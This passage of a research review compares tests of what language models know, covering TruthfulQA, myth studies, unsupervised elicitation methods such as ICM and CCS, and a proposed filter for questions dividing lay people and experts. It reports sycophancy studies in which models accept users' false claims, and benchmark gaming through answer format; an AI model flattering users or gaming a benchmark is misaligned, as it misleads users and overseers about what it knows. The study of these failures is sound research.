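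### Do cut-offs explain the disagreement?

Cut-offs explain the most extreme figures, but not why tests with similar acceptance rates disagree. Given their acceptance rates for Mistral on HellaSwag, TokProb and SelfRef could have agreed on between 2% and 90% of the questions, and they agreed on 49%. All 15 kappas for that model and question set lie between about −0.06 and 0.04. In the two Llama combinations, the highest kappa is 0.23, leaving out the impossible values.

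One possible reason is random noise, since tests whose verdicts were mostly random would agree little better than chance. We can check this by comparing each test's verdicts before and after shuffling the answer options. The table shows this comparison for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, with kappas calculated from the reported overlaps and average acceptance rates.

| Test | Accepted, original order | Accepted, shuffled | Overlap score | Same verdict | Kappa |
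|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokProb | 90.4% | 92.7% | 0.59 | 93% | 0.57 |
| AskCal | 68.3% | 93.1% | 0.31 | 74% | 0.25 |
| Embedding | 76.6% | 75.9% | 0.66 | 86% | 0.62 |
| NOTA | 92.7% | 93.3% | 0.39 | 91% | 0.35 |
| MoreInfo | 93.0% | 92.7% | 0.79 | 97% | 0.78 |
| SelfRef | 52.0% | 51.8% | 0.52 | 68% | 0.36 |

Each test's verdicts agreed more closely with its own verdicts under a changed prompt than with those of any other test. The kappas between different tests average about 0.08 for this model and question set. The verdicts are therefore partly repeatable, and each test seems to measure something the others don't.

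A test's verdicts may have little to do with what a model knows. Mistral correctly answered 50.8% of the MMLU questions that SelfRef accepted and 49.0% of those it rejected. SelfRef's verdicts were almost useless for predicting Mistral's errors, so there is no reason to expect a good test to agree with them. AskCal did better, with 64.8% correct among accepted questions and 34.7% among rejected ones.

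AskCal's overlap score of 0.31 is the lowest of the six in the table because its cut-off moved a long way. The test rejected 317 questions in the original order but only about 69 after the shuffle. Roughly 64 of those 69 were among the original 317, compared with 22 expected by chance, so its ranking of the questions apparently changed little at the low end.

The same test rejected 32–33% of the questions with the original prompt and two versions that had inserted spaces or typos, but only about 8% with the other four altered versions. Models tend to give their confidence in round numbers, so many questions probably share the same confidence. Moving the cut-off from just below that number to just above it switches all of those questions from accepted to rejected.

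Zhao and colleagues also noticed this problem. Their procedure for choosing cut-offs sometimes returned values as high as 0.98, which rejected nearly every question, or as low as 0.01, which accepted nearly every one. When they replaced these extremes with 0.5, AskCal's overlap score on HellaSwag rose from 0.05 to 0.48 after shuffling. After typos, it rose from 0.13 to 0.41, but decision consistency fell from 0.87 to 0.58 because much of the earlier agreement had come from rejecting almost everything.

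SelfRef, MoreInfo and NOTA have no numerical cut-off to adjust, but they have an implicit one, because the model replies "yes" whenever "yes" scores higher than "no". Villuri and colleagues showed with logic puzzles that this cut-off can be badly misplaced even if the scores are informative.

### Comparing scores rather than verdicts

Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for different cut-offs. If one test accepts 95% of the questions and another accepts 10%, the highest possible kappa is (0.15 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.14), or about 0.01, even if both tests rank the questions identically. A low kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the acceptance rates are similar.

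One remedy is to make both tests accept the same share of questions. If each accepts the half of the questions it scores highest, agreement can range from 0% to 100%, and chance agreement is 50%. This requires each test to score every question. TokProb and AskCal already do, and a researcher could obtain scores for SelfRef, MoreInfo and NOTA by recording the probability of the relevant reply instead of the reply itself.

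A rank correlation uses the whole order and needs no cut-off at all. Kendall's tau, for example, considers every pair of questions and asks whether both tests put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs).

Suppose the answers of the invented models A to D were one model's answers to four different questions. Ranking the questions by share of correct answers gives the order A, C, D, B. Ranking them by semantic entropy, from most to least stable, gives A and B tied for first, then C, then D. Three of the six pairs are in the same order in both rankings, two are in opposite order and one is tied, so tau is 1/6, or 0.17. Without B, the stable wrong answer, the two rankings are identical and tau is 1.

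SliCK has only four grades and stated confidence often takes few values, so many pairs are tied. This makes a version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties, such as tau-b, more suitable. Using the shares of correct answers behind SliCK's grades, instead of the grades, would also preserve more information.

If two tests both rank easy questions at the top and obscure ones at the bottom, their rank correlation will be high even if they disagree about every question in between. A researcher who needs a verdict on each question should therefore report both the correlation and how often the tests agree at the cut-off that will be used.

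### Studies that rank the tests

Most other comparisons measure how well each test predicts correct answers. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) compared five groups of confidence estimators on eight open models from the Falcon and Mistral families. The estimators were trained probes, average token probability, stated confidence, the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked about the fact, and agreement in meaning among ten sampled answers.

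The researchers tested the estimators on two tasks. The first was to separate true statements from false ones, which the researchers made by swapping in a wrong object ("Victor Hugo was born in China"). The second was to predict from a question alone whether the model's greedy answer would be correct. The researchers left sampled agreement out of the first task because it requires a question or an unfinished statement.

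Mahaut and colleagues scored the estimators by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which does not depend on any one cut-off. At each cut-off, the curve plots the share of accepted items that are correct against the share of correct items that the estimator accepts. A random ranking scores about the share of items that are correct, which was 0.5 for the statements and between 0.11 and 0.27 for the questions, depending on the model.

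Trained probes scored highest on both tasks. On the statements, they beat average token probability by a mean of 0.3, and only stated confidence from one version of Mistral came close. On the questions, the untrained estimators scored near or below chance for every model except the 40-billion-parameter Falcon assistant.

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The probe for statements was trained on about 54,000 labelled examples, while the other methods had no training. When the researchers applied that probe to statements built from a different dataset, its AUPRC fell by 0.15–0.31. For the prediction task, they calculated token probability from the question rather than from any answer, so its poor result there doesn't show that answer probabilities are uninformative.

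Overall scores again hid changes in individual verdicts. The AUPRC varied little between sets of paraphrases, but the probe's estimates for many individual facts changed sharply with the wording, with standard deviations of up to about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarly, two tests with equal AUPRCs may be wrong on completely different questions.

Gekhman and colleagues made the only direct comparison of SliCK with a form of self-report, P(True), in their 2024 study of fine-tuning. They varied the P(True) cut-off below which they labelled a fact unknown, and measured how often the fine-tuned model answered those facts correctly. When both methods labelled the same share of facts unknown, the model was less accurate on SliCK's unknown facts, so they rated SliCK above P(True). Matching the shares was a sound way to remove the effect of the cut-off. However, the comparison favoured SliCK because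 it measured correct answers to direct questions, which SliCK also counts. It doesn't show how many facts the two methods classified differently, or which method was right about facts that a model holds but can't produce.

### Calibrated scores can still disagree

Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, compared three families of confidence on 7,731 facts with fixed lists of answers:

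- **Intrinsic confidence** uses one wording. The base score is the probability of the top answer, and the margin score subtracts the probability of the runner-up.
- **Paraphrase consistency** uses five wordings. One score is the share of wordings that produce the chosen answer, and another is based on the entropy of the answers. The average score adds up the base scores of the wordings that produce the chosen answer and divides the total by five, so every wording that produces a different answer lowers it.
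- **Linguistic confidence** comes from inserting a word such as "possibly" or "certainly", or a percentage, into the statement and measuring how the base score changes. This differs from asking the model how confident it is.

The researchers measured calibration with the adaptive calibration error, which works like the ECE but puts an equal number of answers in each bin. The table gives the errors for four of the 25 models in their main results.

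| Model | Base | Margin | Average over wordings | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.086 | 0.040 | 0.048 | 0.433 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.114 | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.371 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.193 | 0.117 | 0.053 | 0.436 |
| BERT-base | 0.454 | 0.295 | 0.218 | 0.129 |

The average score had the best Brier score for all 25 models. Kissling and colleagues conclude that confidence is best calibrated when it accounts for inconsistency between wordings. This result supports using several wordings even if a model's token probabilities are available.

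The result needs some caution because the methods did not always judge the same answer. If the five wordings produced different answers, the paper's stated rule was to choose the one with the lowest base score. This odd choice could lower both accuracy and confidence. The entropy score's large errors are also weak evidence against using entropy to rank facts, because entropy is not a probability of being correct.

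Two well-calibrated confidence scores can still disagree about which answers a model knows. Suppose a model answers 70% of its questions correctly. One score gives every answer 70%, and another gives 100% to the correct answers and 0% to the wrong ones. Both are perfectly calibrated, but with a cut-off of 80%, no answers pass on the first score and all the correct ones pass on the second, so the scores agree only on the 30% of answers that are wrong.

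### The comparison nobody has made

No published study seems to compare SliCK, semantic entropy and self-report question by question. Farquhar and colleagues compared how well semantic entropy and P(True) predicted errors overall. Kim and colleagues compared verbal, semantic and internal signals by type of error. Neither comparison shows how often a fact that SliCK grades HighlyKnown would also have low semantic entropy and a high P(True).

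Such a study would not be hard to run on an open model. A researcher could compute semantic entropy from the ten greedy and 160 sampled answers that SliCK collects, although semantic entropy is usually computed from samples of a single prompt. P(True) would require only one more pass through the model for each answer it judges. The researcher could report rank correlations between the three scores, and kappa after matching the tests' acceptance rates.

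It would also be important to run every test twice, with fresh samples and different wordings, because noise limits how strongly two tests can correlate. Under the standard assumption that errors in the two tests are independent,

r_observed = r_true × √(ρ₁ρ₂),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations of each test with a repeat of itself. If these are 0.6 and 0.7, two tests that measure exactly the same thing will correlate at only about 0.65. Without the repeat runs, a researcher who found a correlation of 0.65 could easily conclude that the tests measure different things.

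## What happens to the tests when a popular belief is wrong?

On most questions, the most common answer is also the right one, so a method that finds what people believe will score about as well as one that finds what is true. Researchers use lay–expert questions because they can tell the two methods apart only where a popular belief is wrong.

### A stand-in for models that know more than their supervisors

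Developers train assistants partly on people's labels of which answers are true or which are better. This works only if people can judge the answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, studied a task that people do poorly, which is telling which of two blog posts was written by a man. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time, while a Llama model that the researchers trained without human labels was right 79.7% of the time.

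Future models may know more than their supervisors about more important matters, such as whether a piece of research is sound. Unsupervised elicitation tries to get a model's best answers without labels from people, but it is hard to evaluate when nobody knows the right answers. Lay–expert questions reproduce this situation on a small scale, with answers that experts do know. The lay answer stands for the supervisors' mistake, and the expert consensus is an answer key that the method never sees. For example, a method that labels "yellow" as the true colour of the Sun has recovered the popular view instead of the correct answer, "white".

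Questions with a popular wrong answer are an imperfect stand-in for questions where a model knows more than every supervisor. Experts have published the correct answers, so a model could have learned them by reading. A model that knew more than every supervisor would have had to work some answers out itself.

A wrong result is also ambiguous, because the method may have failed or the model may not know the expert answer. Suppose a method picks the lay answer on 40 of 100 questions and so scores 60%. If the model knows the expert answer to all 100, the method failed to elicit 40% of the expert answers the model knows. If the model doesn't know the expert answer to 30 of those 40, the method failed on only 10 of the 70 questions where it could have succeeded, or 14%.

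### TruthfulQA and its filter

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known set of such questions. Its 817 questions, in 38 categories, are meant to catch "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that are likely in a model's training text. One is whether coughing can stop a heart attack.

Lin and colleagues built the set to target GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time. They first wrote questions that some people would get wrong, sampled several answers to each from GPT-3, and dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, which they did not test on GPT-3.

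The filter made the set harder for GPT-3 in particular. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-3's average truth score was 0.28 on the unfiltered questions, and its score on the whole set implies about 0.14 on the filtered ones. For GPT-J, which was trained on similar text but not used in the filtering, the corresponding scores are 0.29 and 0.24. The filter also removed the questions on which GPT-3 most clearly held the expert answer, so the model probably lacked that answer on a larger share of the remaining questions.

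The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant who had internet access. But Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it didn't assert anything false, so "I have no comment" counted as truthful. The next table also shows how many answers were both true and informative.

| Who answered | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, smallest version | 37.0% | 14.2% |
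| GPT-3, largest version | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, largest version, "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 21.4% |
| Human participant | 94% | 87% |

The "helpful" prompt contained a warning against common myths and an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless the answer was certain. It nearly tripled the share of true answers, but the share that were both true and informative rose by only three percentage points. The prompt mostly made GPT-3 decline more often. This is some evidence that GPT-3 lacked the knowledge, although a different prompt might have brought out more.

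The table also qualifies the paper's claim that larger models are less truthful. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that you smash a mirror, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The first answer is true, but it shows no knowledge of the superstition or the facts.

Two checks suggest that many of the errors came from popular beliefs rather than from odd wording. In the first, the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, such as asking about the origin of chocolate chip cookies instead of fortune cookies. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these questions. In the second, they reworded the original questions, and overall scores barely changed. For example, GPT-3 said that a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds in response to both wordings.

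Lin and colleagues noted that it would be hard to decide systematically whether a model "knows" an answer that it might give under other conditions, and they did not claim to separate missing knowledge from a failure to elicit it.

### Where the benchmark stands now

Newer models do much better. GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of TruthfulQA's questions correctly in the rewording study by Faghih and colleagues, which gave no credit for declining to answer. Researchers still use the questions, and *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) takes 34 of its 142 factual questions from the set.

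*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions, because true and false answers differ in form. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false answer of similar format and length where possible. Their post, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, reports that the strongest model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to the human baseline.

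The new version doesn't fully remove the problem. *judging by the cover* describes a classifier that separates the new version's true answers from its false ones using only six features of the text, such as the number of negations, the amount of hedging and the length. A high score on multiple-choice TruthfulQA may therefore reflect a preference for cautious wording. Newer models may also score well because they saw the questions and answers in training, as the set has been public since 2021.

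### Myths about autism and psychology

More recent studies of popular beliefs differ on whether models or people make more mistakes. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) tested 178 people in Spain and three models, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, on 28 statements about autism. Eighteen were myths, such as "Autistic people have no empathy", and ten were facts, including two repeats to check consistency. People rated each statement from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as agreement. The researchers converted the models' replies to percentages of agreement.

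The error rate was 36.2% for people and averaged 44.8% for the models (41.6% for GPT-4, 44.1% for Claude and 48.7% for Gemini). The researchers suggest that the models did worse because people learn about autism by knowing autistic people, while models have only text. About a fifth of the participants had a close relationship with an autistic person, but the study did not test this explanation.

The headline comparison is doubtful because it doesn't match the paper's own results for individual statements. On average, 21.8% of people agreed with a myth and 28.4% failed to agree with a fact, which gives a human error rate of about 24%, not the reported 36.2%. The reported figure is close to 37%, the average agreement with all 26 distinct statements, true and false. If the reported figures measure agreement rather than error, the models' higher figures don't show that they made more mistakes.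 Readers can't check this because the paper gives no scores for the models on individual statements.

The statements also aren't clear cases of lay–expert questions. No more than 37.2% of participants agreed with any one myth, and a majority agreed with each fact. Almost 90% of the participants held a degree, so a broader sample might have believed more of the myths. Some statements are loosely worded. "They do not adapt to changes" is false of autistic people in general, but a respondent could agree because many do find change difficult. When a model failed to give the expert answer, the researchers did not test whether it held that answer.

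Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, got the opposite result. They asked four models whether 50 statements, such as "We only use 10% of our brains", were true. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 22% and GPT-4o accepted 24%. They compared these rates with human figures of 51% and 63%. However, the correct reply to all 50 was "False", so a model that rejected every statement would get a perfect score without knowing any psychology. Adding true statements, as the autism study did, would expose such a model.

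The same researchers then tried to find out whether the models held the expert answers. They asked each model to explain why a statement was a myth, gave that explanation back to the model and repeated the question. Belief in the myths fell to zero for three models and to 8% for GPT-4o. Koopman and Zuccon conclude that the models had the knowledge to refute the myths. But the request had already told the models that each statement was a myth, and a model that can argue for either side on request hasn't shown which side it takes to be true. When the researchers instead asked for a passage supporting each myth, belief rose to 65% for Llama 3.3, 51% for Gemini and 41% for GPT-4o, though only to 4% for Llama 4.

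### A method without labels that seems to find the truth

Wen and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a method without labels can find expert answers instead of popular ones. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), assigns a label yᵢ, true or false, to every claim xᵢ in a set D. It searches for the labels with the highest score:

U(D) = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − I(D).

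The first term is high if the model can predict each label from the others, for example because all the labels follow a single idea. I(D) counts contradictions, such as "true" labels on two different answers to one question. α sets the balance between the terms. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs any contradictions and keeps changes that raise the score. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score so that it doesn't get stuck.

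The researchers used ICM to label claims from TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 70B, then fine-tuned the model on those labels. The fine-tuned model classified 90.9% of new claims correctly, compared with 92.0% after training on the true labels and 81.9% after training on labels from GPT-4o. The base model classified about 60% correctly when simply asked. If these scores reflect knowledge, most of the base model's errors were elicitation failures, because a model can't learn facts about health or law from its own labels.

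The flaws in TruthfulQA make this conclusion less certain. ICM rewards any consistent way of dividing the claims, and the true and false answers in this set also differ in style. A comment on the forum post *How does an LLM explain it's unsupervised labelling of TruthfulQA?* suggests that a contrast between "nuanced" and "exaggerated" answers is a major part of what such labelling picks up. Training on the true labels could teach a model the same contrast, so the small gap between 90.9% and 92.0% doesn't rule out this explanation. Wen and colleagues argue that the base model's poor score makes it less likely that the model memorised the test answers, but they could not inspect the training data.

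ICM fails when the model has no reason to treat the intended concept as the natural way to divide the examples. To show this, Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one with the word "sun", then asked Llama 70B only which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing. A model of that size can surely spot a word in a poem, but the concept wasn't salient, meaning prominent in how the model judges poems.

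The method works only if truth is more salient to the model than any other consistent way of labelling claims. Truth is more salient than an arbitrary taste in poems, but on a lay–expert question the model could also label claims consistently by "what most people would say". *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that training data protect methods of this kind, because most consistent but false labellings, such as conspiracy theories, contradict what the model has read. That defence is weaker for popular errors, because a model may have read that the Sun is yellow far more often than that it is white.

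### Making another feature more salient than truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested directly what happens when truth has a strong rival. They used base models and three sources of examples:

- **School mathematics (GSM8K).** The model saw one correct and one incorrect solution to a problem and judged which was more correct. The researchers picked one of the two at random and gave it an extra feature. In one version, the prompt mentioned that "a professor said" its answer was right. In the others, the solution had extra punctuation or a different tense.
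- **Political comments (LIAR).** Each comment had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. The prompt asked for one of them.
- **News comments (Civil Comments).** The prompt asked whether a comment was toxic or whether it was sexually explicit.

The comparison covered methods that use no labels and methods that use labels only from an easier task. The second approach, easy-to-hard generalisation, relies on the hope that a model trained to be truthful on questions people can check will also be truthful on questions they can't.

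| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | compares the model's scores for a positive and a negative reply, without examples |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompt | puts the model's own earlier labels in the prompt and repeats |
| CCS (Contrast-Consistent Search) | finds a direction in the hidden states along which "Yes" and "No" to the same claim get opposite, confident scores |
| PCA (principal component analysis) | uses the direction along which the "Yes" and "No" states differ most from claim to claim |
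| Easy-to-hard probe | learns from labelled claims about which of two numbers is larger |
| Combined probe | trains on the CCS objective and the easy labels together |
| Ensembles | combine 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions, weighted by mutual agreement or by success on the easy task |

For comparison, the researchers included prompts with random labels, random probes, and "ceiling" versions trained or prompted with the correct labels. A ceiling helps distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to elicit it. If a method does badly where its ceiling does well, the model probably has usable information that the method missed, but if both do badly, the model may lack the information.

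CCS and PCA can divide claims into two groups but can't determine which group is true, for the same reason that semantic entropy can't distinguish stable knowledge from stable error. Canavan and colleagues therefore labeled the groups whichever way gave the better AUROC, which requires the answer key. In a real application without a key, someone would have to choose the labels another way.

Including the professor's opinion in the prompt reduced accuracy the most. With Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense changed it by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the loss of accuracy depends on how salient the feature is to the model.

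On the political comments, every method matched the political labels better than the factual ones when the prompt asked for political leaning. When the prompt asked for factual correctness, every method except the PCA ensembles still did. This may be partly because an 8-billion-parameter model doesn't know, for example, whether a politician's claim about a state budget was accurate. On the news comments, when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, every label-free or easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

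Canavan and colleagues did not test popular misconceptions. The professor's opinion is the closest thing to one in their experiment, but it appears in the prompt, whereas a popular belief comes from the model's training. The experiment therefore shows that these methods can pick out what somebody thinks instead of what is true, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen on questions where lay people and experts disagree.

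### Questions that the model cannot answer

A good method should also give low confidence when the model has no answer to find. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They wanted high scores for correct solutions, low scores for incorrect ones and middling scores for the political claims.

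They measured success in two ways. One was the AUROC on the mathematics alone, and the other was relative confidence:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / (½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²).

Here G is the set of scores on mathematics, P is the set of scores on political claims, and μ_G and μ_P are their averages. If G and P have the same distribution, the result is 0.5. If their averages are equal but the mathematics scores have ten times the variance, it is 0.91, which is the kind of result a method should produce. It falls towards zero if a method gives the political claims more extreme scores, or if it only separates mathematics from politics.

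With Llama 3.1 70B, some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but every label-free or easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 0.6. CCS mostly separated the two sources. Canavan and colleagues write in their own summary of the paper that bootstrapped prompting classified all politically liberal answers as correct.

These results don't show how the methods treat missing facts, because a political value judgement has no correct answer, whereas a lay–expert question has one that the model may not have learned. The researchers also acknowledge that mixing mathematics with politics is unrealistic. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a confident label as a sign that the model holds an answer.

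The third challenge, unbalanced data, also matters for sets of myths, because a set of only lay answers contains only false claims. On the mathematics problems, CCS and PCA did about as well or better when every training solution was wrong as when half were, but significantly worse when every solution was right. Canavan and colleagues also asked models to pick out malicious sequences of computer commands after training on examples that were 99% or 100% safe. Only the easy-to-hard probe on the 70-billion-parameter model exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87, and that probe doesn't use those examples. Ensembles and combined probes sometimes helped with one of the three challenges, but no method was reliable on any of them.

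### The four Sun models side by side

The invented models from the Sun example show how a popular error affects each test. The table puts their scores together.

| Test | Uses the expert answer? | A (always white) | B (always yellow) | C (half white, half yellow) | D (four colours equally) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among all 20 answers | no | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Semantic entropy of the 16 sampled answers | no | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.26 |
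| Correct answers out of 20 | yes | 20 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| SliCK grade | yes | HighlyKnown | Unknown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown |
| Re-elicitation label | yes | no error | confabulation | semantic illusion or no error | semantic illusion or confabulation |
| A perfect P(IK) | only in training, on other questions | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

C's re-elicitation label depends on which wording counts as the original, and D's depends on whether sampled answers count.

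Model B looks as knowledgeable as model A on both measures of stability, and more knowledgeable than C and D, which sometimes give the expert answer. But B comes last on every count of correct answers. A researcher choosing questions that B knows would keep the Sun question if they selected by stability and discard it if they selected by correct answers.

Both could be wrong about what B holds, because B's column would look the same whether or not B had learned that the Sun is white. If a label-free method then labelled "yellow" as true, the method would have failed only if B had learned the expert answer, since otherwise there would be no expert answer in B to find.

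## How should questions that divide lay people and experts be filtered?

Before testing a method on lay–expert questions, a researcher needs a filter that shows on which of them the model holds the expert answer.

The filter can use the answer key even if the method under study can't, because the method still receives the questions without their answers. But the selection itself can leak information. If the popular answer to every question in the set is wrong, a method can score well by rejecting the popular answer each time.

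### Keeping questions that the model always answers correctly

Researchers who study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them, have a similar problem. A model that repeats a user's false claim may be giving way to the user, or it may not know better. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, therefore kept only questions that the model could already answer. Under a neutral prompt, the correct answer y had to meet two conditions:

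log P(y) − log P(y′) ≥ 1, and

at least 80% of 50 sampled answers are correct.

Here y′ is the most probable other answer, and the samples are drawn at a temperature of 1. The first condition requires the correct answer to be about 2.7 times as probable as y′. The second is usually harder to meet, because an answer with a probability of 0.8 is already at least four times as probable as any other answer. The first condition therefore matters mainly when an answer with a probability below 0.8 makes up 80% of the samples by chance.

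After this filter, Qwen3-30B-Instruct agreed with nearly all users' correct claims and almost none of their false ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues attribute this partly to the strict filter. The questions were also easy, such as 18 − 12, so the filter may not be the main reason.

Other models can pass a neutral test and still fail when the user endorses a false claim. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, gave Google's Flan-PaLM models 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected nearly all of them. When the user claimed to agree with the false sum, the models tended to accept it.

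In both studies, the researchers introduce error by adding a user's opinion to a question that the model has already answered correctly. On a lay–expert question, the popular belief can affect the model's answer even when the user gives no opinion. An "always correct" rule therefore removes every question on which the model gives the lay answer by default, and those are the questions the researcher wants to study.

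Suppose a model gives the expert answer by default on 50 of 100 questions. On another 20 it knows the expert answer but gives the lay one by default, and on the last 30 it doesn't know the expert answer. An "always correct" rule keeps only the first 50. On those, a perfect method and a method that only repeats the model's default answer both score 100%, so the filtered set can't distinguish them. On the 20 discarded questions where the model knows the expert answer but doesn't give it by default, the perfect method scores 100% and the other scores zero.

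### Keeping or sorting the rest

An "ever correct" rule, such as the re-elicitation test of Kim and colleagues, would keep those 20 questions if at least one wording got the model to give the expert answer. It would also keep any of the other 30 that the model guessed correctly.

Wei and colleagues had this problem with a simpler rule. While fine-tuning models to ignore users' opinions, they dropped every training claim that a model misjudged when it saw no opinion. Each model judged each claim once, choosing "agree" or "disagree". If a model knew 20% of the claims and guessed the rest, 60% would pass the filter, and the model would know only a third of those.

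The filter still made a difference for larger models. Flan-PaLM-62B was almost perfectly accurate on the false sums when the researchers removed every claim it had misjudged, but behaved erratically when they removed none. The 8-billion-parameter model always agreed with the false sums after training, however strict the filter was. Wei and colleagues suggest that it had passed the filter by guessing, which would make the filter useless for that model.

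Sorting the questions into three groups avoids having to choose between the two rules. In the first group, the model gives the expert answer by default. In the second, it gives the lay answer by default, but the expert answer can be recovered. In the third, nothing recovers the expert answer. A method should keep the expert answers in the first group and find them in the second. The third group can't be used to test the method, because the model may not know the expert answers.

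### The filter step by step

No published study seems to have combined these rules into a filter for questions that divide lay people and experts. The following procedure uses published methods where they exist, and the rest is an untested proposal.

1. **Check the key.** The researcher records the expert answer, the lay answer and the evidence for each. When Lin and colleagues had an outsider choose between a true and a false answer to 100 TruthfulQA questions, the outsider disagreed with the key on 7%. Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these were the outsider's mistakes. If the key is wrong, a model that knows the right answer will look as if it never recovers it.
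2. **Write the wordings.** Ten go into the filter, the number at which the labels of Kim and colleagues settled, and another ten are set aside for the evaluation. A person checks all of them for hints.
3. **Collect open answers.** The model answers each of the ten filtering wordings in a new conversation, once with greedy decoding and several times with sampling.
4. **Sort the questions.** A question goes into the "default expert" group if at least nine greedy answers match the expert answer. It goes into the "recoverable" group if at least six match the lay answer and the expert answer appears at least once, in either kind of answer. It goes into the "never recovered" group if the expert answer never appears. All other questions count as unsettled. These cut-offs are a proposal, and like those used with SliCK they are partly arbitrary.
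5. **Confirm the recoverable group.** The researcher looks for evidence that the expert answers were not guesses.
6. **Run the controls.** These include questions on which lay people and experts agree, and questions for which the researcher knows whether the model has the answer.
7. **Evaluate the method.** The researcher uses the ten unused wordings and gives a separate score for each group.

The Sun example has four wordings instead of ten, so the cut-offs become all four for the expert answer and at least three for the lay answer. With these cut-offs, model A is in the default expert group, model B is in the never recovered group, and model C is unsettled. Model D enters the recoverable group because its greedy answers are all yellow and some of its sampled answers are white. Step 5 should remove it, because it gives orange and red just as often as white.

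### Guessing on two-option questions

Suppose a model favors neither answer to a two-option question and guesses. If its answers to ten wordings are independent and each has a 50% chance of being correct, the probability of exactly k correct answers is C(10, k)/2¹⁰. The model will get at least one answer right 99.9% of the time and at least nine right 1.1% of the time. An "ever correct" rule therefore keeps almost every guessed question, while a rule that requires nine correct answers removes nearly all of them.

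The table applies the cut-offs from step 4 to the ten greedy answers.

| Correct answers out of 10 | Group | Share of guessed questions |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | default expert | 1.1% |
| 5 to 8 | unsettled | 61.2% |
| 1 to 4 | recoverable | 37.6% |
| 0 | never recovered | 0.1% |

If a model guessed on 100 two-option questions, about 38 would end up in the recoverable group, which matters most. Requiring two correct answers instead of one would only reduce this to 37. Running the filter again with ten new wordings would help more, but 14% of guessed questions would still enter the group both times. Counts alone can't remove the guessed questions, because a model that recovers the expert answer in three of ten wordings has the same count as one that guessed and was unlucky.

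The calculation is a worst case for lay–expert questions. A model that hasn't learned the expert answer has often learned the lay answer and gives it every time, as model B does. Random guessing is more likely if the model has learned neither.

A fixed preference for one option breaks the assumption of independence. If a model chooses "(A)" whenever it is unsure, it gets ten out of ten without knowing anything when the expert answer is option A in every wording, and zero when it is option B. If the expert answer is A on half of the questions, half of the guessed questions would enter the default expert group, instead of 1.1%. Even a model that chooses A only 90% of the time when unsure gets at least nine out of ten 74% of the time when A is the expert answer.

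If the expert answer comes first in five wordings and second in the other five, a model that always chooses A gets exactly five right, which reveals this preference. This ordering doesn't reveal a preference for "yes", which made one of Villuri and colleagues' models accept every conclusion it was given. Half of the wordings of a yes-or-no question should have "yes" as the correct answer ("Is the Sun white when seen from space?") and half "no" ("Is the Sun yellow when seen from space?").

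Open questions reduce these problems because there is no list of options to favour, and a guess has to hit one answer among many. Unlike two-option questions, they also help test whether the model is guessing whenever it departs from the lay answer. If it is, the expert answer should appear no more often than plausible wrong answers. For example, a model might answer "yellow" 15 times and "white" five times, but never "orange" or "red". If it had chosen independently and evenly among white, orange and red those five times, all five answers would be white only 0.4% of the time.

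The check is weaker if one of the alternatives is an obvious second choice. A model could also repeat the same guess, so the five answers should come from several wordings of the question. Some questions are hard to make open-ended. "Can coughing stop a heart attack?" can become "What effect does coughing have on a heart attack?", but then the grader has to interpret longer answers.

### Asking what an expert would say

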